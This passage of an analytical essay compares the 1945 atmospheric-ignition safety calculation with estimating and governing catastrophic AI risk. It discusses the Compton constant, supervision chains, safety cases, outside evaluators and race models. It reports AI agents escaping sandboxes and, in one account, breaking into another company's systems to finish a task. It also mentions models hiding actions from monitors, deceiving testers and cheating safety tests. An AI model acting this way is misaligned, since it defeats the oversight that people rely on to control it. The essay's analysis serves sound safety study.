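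A warning about ignition would have met the same suspicion. If American physicists had found a real danger in 1944 and told Moscow or Berlin to stop, a government in a race would have wondered whether its rival was trying to slow it down. The best remedy is an argument that the other side's physicists can check. Bethe offered part of one in 1946, but a full argument would have had to discuss how hot a bomb gets and how it heats its surroundings, which the governments wanted to keep secret.

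Soviet secrecy also kept information from the physicists who needed it. Soviet intelligence had data on the deuterium–tritium reaction from 1945, but Sakharov and his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg were not allowed to see it and assumed a cross section many tens of times too small. In March 1949 the weapons designer Yuli Khariton asked Beria to give the data to Igor Tamm, who led their group. Officials refused to show Tamm the intelligence documents but sent him the numbers in April without naming the source. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar data twelve days earlier. An underestimate of that size could have hidden a real danger in a safety calculation, though it did no harm in a weapon study.

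The Americans could only guess how careful the Germans were. Popp and colleagues note that General Groves worried that the Nazis might use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to speed up production. Expecting a rival to be careless is a good reason both to share a safety result with it and to hurry. Wartime secrecy ruled out sharing, and the Manhattan Project was already hurrying.

### The unilateralist's curse

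When several programmes can each take a step that affects everyone, the one most confident that the step is safe decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. It arises even if every programme is careful and wants the best for humanity, because they all make occasional mistakes and the step happens if just one of them wrongly judges it safe.

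Suppose a test would ignite the atmosphere, and five programmes study the question independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the test is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With two programmes the figure would be 19 per cent, and with ten, 65 per cent.

A rule requiring agreement would change these odds. The next table also shows how often caution would stop a safe test, assuming each programme has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a test to be dangerous.

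| Rule for five independent programmes | Chance that a dangerous test goes ahead | Chance that a safe test is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any programme may act alone | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least three must judge it safe | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must judge it safe | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

For an ordinary experiment, allowing a dangerous test and blocking a safe one might be equally bad, so a majority vote would be a sensible compromise. If the dangerous test would kill everyone, it makes sense to accept a much higher chance of blocking a safe one. But the calculation assumes that the programmes make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty theory, they will all be wrong together, and the danger stays at 10 per cent whichever rule they adopt.

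Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest a remedy that doesn't need a vote. A programme can treat the restraint of others as evidence that it has made a mistake. Suppose a test is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each programme judges correctly nine times out of ten. A programme that finds the test safe should put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. If it learns that another programme has independently found the test dangerous, it should raise its estimate to 50 per cent, or to 90 per cent if two others have.

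A rival's restraint is evidence of danger only if the rival held back because of that danger. Germany abandoned the bomb because it had decided that one would take too long, a reason unrelated to whether nitrogen would ignite. But an American who learned in 1943 only that Germany had abandoned the bomb might have wondered whether Heisenberg had found something that Bethe had missed. A programme has to know the reasons for a rival's decision to learn anything from it, and wartime secrecy hid the reasons even more thoroughly than the decision.

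In July 1945 only the United States was close to testing a bomb, so the chance of a mistaken test depended almost entirely on one programme's judgement. By October 1964 five countries had exploded nuclear weapons. The curse did not multiply the danger of ignition with each new country, because the first judgement had been correct and the later programmes could see the test's result, but they had no such evidence about steps that nobody had yet taken.

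## Can AI developers make a comparable calculation?

AI developers have no equivalent of LA-602. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated how fast hot air loses energy, but nobody knows how to do a similar calculation of the chance that an advanced AI system will escape human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks companies should have to calculate that chance anyway before they build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. "They have to calculate the percentage," he told the Guardian in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

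### The Compton constant

The percentage he means is the Compton constant, the chance that a powerful AI escapes human control. Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, point out in proposing it that other dangerous industries already work to numerical limits. American limits include a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors.

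One way to estimate the risk from AI is to calculate how often human supervision of it would fail. People may not be able to follow what a much more capable system is doing, but a trusted AI might supervise one slightly stronger than itself. If that works, the stronger system becomes the trusted supervisor of the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 51 per cent of the time, which gives a Compton constant of 49 per cent.

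Tegmark told the Guardian that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure does not appear in the paper's main text, but it probably comes from the results on chains of supervision. The calculated success rates in four simplified tests were 9.4, 10.0, 13.5 and 51.7 per cent, so supervision would fail about nine times in ten in three of them. In the fourth, a supervisor guessing at random would succeed half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance.

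These results depend on several assumptions:

- The stronger AI is trying to defeat its supervisor. In the tests it did so because the researchers had told it to.
- It is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. At that gap the stronger player should win ten games out of eleven.
- Trends measured on existing models continue in a straight line to far more capable ones.
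- Each step in the chain succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- Supervision is the only safeguard.

The 90 per cent figure is therefore conditional. A superintelligence would probably escape if it wanted to and only this kind of supervision stood in its way. Engels and colleagues are more cautious than Tegmark was in the interview. They write that their method would estimate the Compton constant once researchers had applied it in more realistic settings.

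They also consider what happens if developers run the risk again and again. If p is the Compton constant, τ the time between attempts, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The time at which this chance falls to one half is the control half-life:

half-life = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

| Chance of losing control at each attempt | Attempts until the chance of keeping control falls to half | Time, with one attempt every six months |
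|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1 million | 231,000 | 116,000 years |
| 1% | 69 | 34 years |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.6 years |

The half-life grows in proportion to the time between attempts. At a 10 per cent risk per attempt, making one attempt every two years would lengthen it from 3.3 years to about 13.

Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules. It might, but if the companies all used the same model, they would share its mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the number was right.

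### Why nitrogen was easier

The physicists could list what might react in air, and LA-602 left open only the possibility that the burning could spread in some unknown way. AI developers have no comparable list of the ways they could lose control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes "novel failures not captured" by the company's existing tests, which appeared when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. That was sensible, but adding failures to a list as they occur doesn't show how many are still missing.

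LA-602's policy of exaggerating every doubtful quantity worked because physics limited how far they could be exaggerated. AI developers have no comparable limit. A cautious analyst would assume that the system will try to escape, that it can succeed, and that it can hide both its intent and its ability. The upper limit on the risk would then be 100 per cent, which does not help anyone decide whether to go ahead.

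AI developers can still use half of the method, by assuming the worst about what a system will try to do and then testing whether it could succeed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, in which it trains them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found and fixed previously unknown flaws through these exercises. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately found several more weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Such tests show what the attackers tried and failed to do, but a more capable attacker might succeed, whereas the upper limit on the nitrogen cross section does not depend on anyone's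 ability.

LA-602 could also plot its safety factor against temperature. AI developers have no agreed quantity to use in place of temperature. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the improvement from reasoning in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

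A safe result also proves less about AI than it did about Trinity. Repeating Trinity added no new risk of ignition, but the control half-life is calculated as if each attempt carried a separate risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a method of controlling AI is fundamentally flawed and always fails, and otherwise it always works. After ten attempts, the chance of still being in control is 90 per cent. If each attempt instead carries its own 10 per cent risk, the chance is only 35 per cent. Real systems probably fall somewhere between. Success with one model is some evidence about the next, but the next is usually more capable, so the step is more like moving from Trinity to a much larger bomb than like repeating Trinity.

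AI models, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when they are being tested. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that this makes safety testing circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or disinclined to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. He adds that a company has to run a model to test it, so if the model is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are the first to be exposed. By contrast, Zucker and Reynolds could measure nitrogen in a cyclotron at Oak Ridge without any chance of igniting the air.

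People disagree about how far present AI systems have goals. Tegmark, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, says they now have goals of their own. His example is an OpenAI agent that spent four and a half days on a test task in July 2026, then broke out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, because this was the best way it had found to complete the task. The same facts also fit a more modest description, in which OpenAI set the goal and the agent pursued it by unauthorised means. Even on that description, the danger depends on what the system is trying to achieve and how it responds to obstacles. The atmospheric ignition calculation did not have to account for such behaviour, because a burning front in air does not look for a way round the energy losses that would put it out.

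### Ratings and safety cases

Developers publish system cards and risk reports instead of a probability of catastrophe. A system card reports how a new model did in safety tests, and a risk report gives a company's broader view of the dangers and its safeguards against them. The ratings in these documents usually describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated Critical could open unprecedented new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a model at either level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* similarly describes the purpose of such policies as keeping risks at an acceptable level. Neither phrase sets a probability of catastrophe at which the company must stop.

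The 2025 framework was also least developed on loss of control. OpenAI had mature tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and for AI that improves AI. It put long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group, and was still working out how these might lead to a disaster and how to measure the ability to cause one.

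In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to LA-602. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

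The guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover what happens when the company's staff or customers start using a model. By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

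A safety case is supposed to exist before the run continues, which is an improvement on LA-602, which came after the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

A written argument does not guarantee restraint, however. Häggström notes that OpenAI, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, judged the model probably not yet capable of replicating by itself but said that further research was needed "to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. He compares this with the last sentence of LA-602, which is also a call for more work, though he wrongly places that report before Trinity. It was written afterward, which makes the comparison less flattering to OpenAI,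 which had its caveat in writing when it released GPT-4.

### Who checks the argument

Most of the people who check OpenAI's safety cases work for OpenAI. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 describes the procedure. Another employee writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, the company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every run that relied on it.

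The dissenting report is close to the work of the "red team" that Ord thinks the Manhattan Project should have had. Ord also suggested a second group of experts working independently. OpenAI moved towards that on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

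In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the four evaluators are good choices, but points out that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the gap weakens its conclusions. This is far more openness than existed in 1945, but other researchers may still have to accept an important step of the argument without seeing the evidence. Outside review is also incomplete if nobody checks the fixes. The Straits Times notes that when METR and Redwood reported their findings in October, they had not verified that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses.

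Governments have a limited part in this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic and "systemic" risks as defined in Californian and European law. The United States still had no mandatory national safety regime in September 2026, when Lehane (2026) called for one on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company's December proposal would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It does not settle who would enforce this.

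### Odds of catastrophe and who accepts them

Some AI leaders have publicly given odds of catastrophe, but not from a safety case. The estimates below are from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The last column compares them with the three-in-a-million figure that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

| Person | Stated chance of catastrophe | Multiple of Compton's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | 33,000–67,000 |
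| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 33,000–83,000 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | 67,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | 333,000 |

Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no number but considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people are referring to extinction, others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton says that anyone who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers have no better foundation than Compton's, which Bethe said Compton made up on the spot.

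These figures also differ from Compton's in that they estimate how large the risk is, whereas his was a limit on the risk he would accept. Musk and Amodei run companies that build advanced AI, but their estimates are not necessarily risks they have accepted. Either man might think that his own company adds little to the total, or that rivals would go ahead without him.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue that person's "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2 per cent, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. This is about 6,700 times Compton's threshold and, with 8 billion people alive, corresponds to 160 million expected deaths.

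Häggström does not give his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying a limit to each release separately. If every new model from every company carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be gone after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

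A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström doesn't rest his case on such calculations, because he accepts that philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That disagreement matters little when the risk is 10 or 20 per cent, since people routinely refuse much smaller risks of death. He gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to lift. Any sane passenger would refuse if the jump had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

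One objection is that advanced AI might bring far more than five minutes. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept a 1 per cent risk of dying in an operation that is likely to cure it. Häggström replies that the possible loss is larger too, but whether it outweighs the benefit depends on how much good someone expects from AI and how much they think could go wrong.

Häggström's argument about consent still holds despite this objection, because the patient can refuse the operation and the passengers can refuse the jump, whereas AI companies have not asked the people they put at risk. He admits that the medical rule can't simply be extended to everyone on Earth, since giving each person a veto would stop every large project. He instead calls for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he wrote that nothing of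 the kind existed. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders now say that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The company nevertheless continues to train stronger models without having obtained anyone's consent.

### Will AI fears go the same way?

One can also draw the opposite lesson from the ignition question: physicists had a frightening idea, competent analysis showed that it was wrong, and the catastrophe did not happen. In *On AI Doom*, the blogger newellstreet lists it first among past fears of human extinction and observes that the physicists did the calculation and mostly stopped worrying.

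Oppenheimer traveled across the country because of the alarm over atmospheric ignition, and it troubled Compton for years. A fear can therefore be sincere, long-lived and common among distinguished scientists, and still be unfounded. This weakens the argument that AI must be dangerous because so many experts say so.

But a record of false alarms is weak evidence about the next one. Under a standard rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). After ten false alarms, the chance that the eleventh is real is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, which is not far below Hinton's guess. Getting it down to Compton's threshold of three in a million would take more than 333,000 false alarms. The rule treats all the fears as alike and assumes no other knowledge, so the 8 per cent is only a rough illustration.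 Still, the calculation shows that reassurance at the level Compton required has to come from studying the danger itself. The record also has the same weakness as the record of safe nuclear tests, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it.

Nuclear history also contains warnings that came true. Newson was right that the underwater test at Bikini would poison the water, and Joliot was right about chain reactions, though not about their spreading to the whole planet. Both of Joliot's ideas would have sounded far-fetched to a layman, and people could tell which was right only by working through the physics.

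The comparison with ignition favours the sceptics only if they have an analysis of AI comparable to Bethe's analysis of atmospheric ignition. They could argue that present systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. This resembles the argument that Trinity was far too small to ignite the air, and it may be just as sound for the models it covers. But LA-602 covered bombs of any size, whereas this argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and it gets weaker as models approach the capability needed to cause such a loss of control.

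A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that makes a case against AI doom, offers a more general argument. The commenter reasons that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to take control of the world, and that this is extremely unlikely because specialists do better than generalists. Another participant replies that an unspecialised AI might surpass the best human specialists, given enough time.

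This is the right kind of argument because it is based on something a takeover would require and a reason to think that requirement will not be met. Weaver and Wood dismissed ignition in the same way in 1979. But they could calculate how much energy air would lose, whereas nobody has measured how much of an advantage specialisation would give people over a far more capable machine. The argument also covers only a single AI seizing power, not many specialised systems gradually becoming impossible to supervise. Bethe's argument satisfied the specialists within days, while AI researchers' estimates of the risk still range from negligible to 99.99 per cent.

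## What does the case imply for states racing to build advanced AI?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote the recommendation as a sign that the idea of racing was gaining influence in Washington. Its wording concerns funding and speed, and has nothing to do with atmospheric ignition. But the ignition decision was part of the Manhattan Project too, and it suggests an argument from precedent:

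1. A state fears that a rival will be the first to build a powerful technology.
2. Building it might cause a disaster that destroys both sides.
3. The builders judge the danger in private and find it acceptable.
4. They go ahead, and the disaster doesn't happen.

This argument would imply that a state in the same position today may reasonably go ahead too. The good outcome in 1945 does little to support that, because air cannot sustain the reaction and Trinity would not have ignited the atmosphere however badly the physicists had reasoned. The argument has to rest on how the physicists decided, and on whether the United States and China are in the same position now as the Manhattan Project was then.

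### A rival, real or imagined

American officials feared a German bomb programme that hardly existed. China does build advanced AI, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not talk or behave in public as though it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

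Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme. In 1944 Samuel Goudsmit had to follow an army into Europe to learn what German physicists had done. But Katzke and Futerman point out that, with present methods, a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other states could easily observe. American leaders can therefore check whether their fear of a rival is justified much better than Groves could.

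States building advanced AI also have more reason to test the belief that a rival is racing them. In 1942 the American fear of a German bomb was secret, so Germany could not respond to it by racing. Today American politicians and companies talk publicly about an AI race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join one if that idea becomes widely accepted.

### A shared danger and a private judgement

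Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race must accept that AI, like ignition, could destroy both sides. A superintelligence that could overpower every army on Earth could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control.

Unlike the risk of atmospheric ignition, the danger from an AI system depends partly on how carefully its developers train and contain it. A government can therefore believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, whereas no physicist could have believed that one of two similar bombs was less likely to ignite the air.

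The judgement is still largely private, although the people making it now work for companies instead of a government laboratory. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026) that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's internet regulator recently began to require safety tests and protection against loss of control, but several ministries share supervision, and none is a specialised AI safety body.

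The biggest difference is that the physicists at Trinity had a strong argument that the disaster could not happen when they decided to proceed, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The precedent therefore supports going ahead only after competent people have shown that a catastrophe is practically impossible, not while they still disagree about whether the chance is tiny or one in five.

### The Manhattan trap

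Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want a race, and argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. They do not try to estimate how dangerous AI is.

Two assumptions matter most. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. This advantage has to arrive suddenly, because rivals could catch up or interfere if it came gradually. The other is that states are rational, understand what is at stake, and care above all about their own survival.

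But a rational rival that saw such an advantage coming would have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid an attack, and problems with each. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard with a project that large. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

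A sudden leap in capability would also leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. The table shows what one state gains from each outcome. The printed paper has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, so the table here follows their explanation instead.

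| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to exceed 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that the worse a race would be, the less trust an agreement needs, and that inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

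This depends on both governments believing that a race would be terrible. If one of them thought the danger was exaggerated and valued winning alone at 12, it would race regardless of what the other did. Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but companies now sell the most advanced models they train, so the same data centres serve both purposes. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

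Their first assumption is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, an attack on data centres is less likely, but the military case for racing is also weaker.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow anyone down

Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's remark about Nazi slavery and call it an extreme position. To show how a state might reason instead, they imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the United States regards Chinese domination as being as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. If it thought domination a tenth as bad, and expected China to keep control of its AI, holding back would be better, because a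 20 per cent chance of domination would then be equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of extinction, which is less than the 10 per cent risk from building.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further, with a model in which the severity of the disaster has no effect on when a competitor deploys AGI. It has two players. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

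- V, the value of AGI that works as intended
- S, the share of that value that goes to the follower
- π, the probability that the AGI is safe
- D, the cost of a disaster to each player
- I, the leader's cost of deploying

The payoffs are

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The term (1 − π) × D, the expected cost of a disaster, is the same in both lines because a disaster harms both players equally. A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Setting the two payoffs equal makes the disaster term cancel, which leaves

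V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

D does not appear in this formula. The probability of safety does, but only because an AGI that fails earns the leader nothing.

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The next table shows how valuable AGI must be for a player to deploy to avoid coming second, and how valuable it must be for deploying to be worthwhile.

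| Cost of a disaster to each player | Value at which a player deploys to avoid coming second | Value at which deploying benefits the leader | Value at which it benefits the two players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". With a disaster loss of 10 and an AGI worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. A larger disaster loss widens the gap without making either player wait longer.

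The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so that a rival's acceleration is the default. But a small change to the model shows how much depends on it. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if this player does not. If the winner still takes everything, the value at which the player deploys becomes

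V = (I + (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D) / π

When the rival is certain to race (r = 1), the disaster term disappears and the answer is the same as Tan's. When there is even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back (r = 0.9), the size of the disaster matters again. If the disaster means a loss of 1,000, the player waits until AGI is worth about 26 instead of 1.25.

Compton's rule, by contrast, forbids any chance of ending mankind, whatever the prize and whatever the rival does. In Tan's model, a player who shared Compton's horror of extinction would still deploy at 1.25, because refusing would only let someone else cause the disaster. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence is different because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. Each side has more reason to wait when a war would be more destructive.

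If Germany had been certain to explode a similar bomb, the American test would have added nothing to the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because the world would have faced that risk anyway. By 1945 no German bomb was coming, so the test added the full risk. Rival AI projects are less likely to carry equal risk, because one developer may be more careful than another.

Tan shows that this can make matters worse. If a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect everyone. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the disaster cost, D, by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If D is 10 and a player rates its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, the premium is 1. That covers the cost of deploying, so the player would go ahead even if AGI were worth nothing.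 A greater potential disaster makes such a player deploy sooner. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though only one developer can be right that it is the safest. Tan also connects the reasoning with the unilateralist's curse.

Tan's remedies try to change what the players stand to gain or lose. The leader could post a bond that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The forfeit has to come before any disaster, because nobody could collect the bond afterwards. The bond would have to equal twice the cost of a disaster to make the leader as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires, and Tan admits that no company or state could pay that much if the disaster were global ruin. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example with a disaster cost of 10, giving the follower 40 per cent of the value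 would raise the deployment point from 1.25 to 6.25.

An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) gives more reason for hope. As Tan describes it, cooperation becomes stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race in progress. Tan's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman likewise depends on whether a government can still expect its rival to stop.

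### The case against falling behind

Many people in government and industry think losing to China is the greater danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake American AI by 2030. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship rule indefinitely. If he is right, holding back could be an irreversible mistake.

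Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending more time on safety when it mattered most. Tan's model shows how this might work. It assumes that safety improves with research time t according to

π = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 per year, two years of research give a 37 per cent chance of disaster, and a third year cuts it to 22 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a country with a year's lead could make a real improvement in safety, provided it was willing to wait.

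That proviso is hard to meet, because a government that says it must win no matter what will struggle to stop a year before it expects to succeed. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration, while seeking "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned with human goals. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack before the United States succeeds, and not to resist the terms the United States would then impose.

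A lead may also not last long. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figure predates 2026 models, but it shows how quickly rivals can catch up. If the follower soon gets much of the benefit, S in Tan's model is well above zero, and there is less reason to rush.

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three ways racing could go wrong: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI it produces. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. They think war over AI is far from certain, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. But they see a greater danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

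Loss of control changes the comparison most, because winning the race can lead to it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They liken this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which is almost the reverse of Compton's rule. The case for racing is strongest if China would otherwise certainly build superintelligence and would do so less safely, but so far there is little evidence for either claim.

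### Could the Americans have shared the ignition result?

One way to reduce a danger to everyone is to tell rivals about it. In 1942, sharing the physics in Bethe's answer would have revealed little, because physicists had discussed it openly before the war. But a message to Berlin about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air would have revealed that American physicists expected such a bomb to work, just as German officials were deciding that one would take too long.

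Sharing the details of LA-602 with a rival would have been riskier than sharing only its conclusion. Someone could have written up the report's first argument without revealing how a bomb works, but the later pages discuss how much of a bomb's energy turns into radiation and how deuterium would behave, which might have helped a rival design a hydrogen bomb.

The value of sharing the result would also have depended on what it was. If the calculation had shown that air could ignite, even a purely selfish American government would have wanted Berlin to know. A reassuring result was less urgent to share, since it might only have removed a reason for Germany to hesitate.

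AI findings vary in the same way. The table gives a rough idea of what a rival could learn from each kind.

| Finding | How it could reduce the danger | How it could help a rival build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has escaped its test environment | The rival can check its own models for the same behaviour | Slightly, by showing what such a model can do |
| Evidence that models can cheat a safety test | The rival stops relying on that test | Hardly at all |
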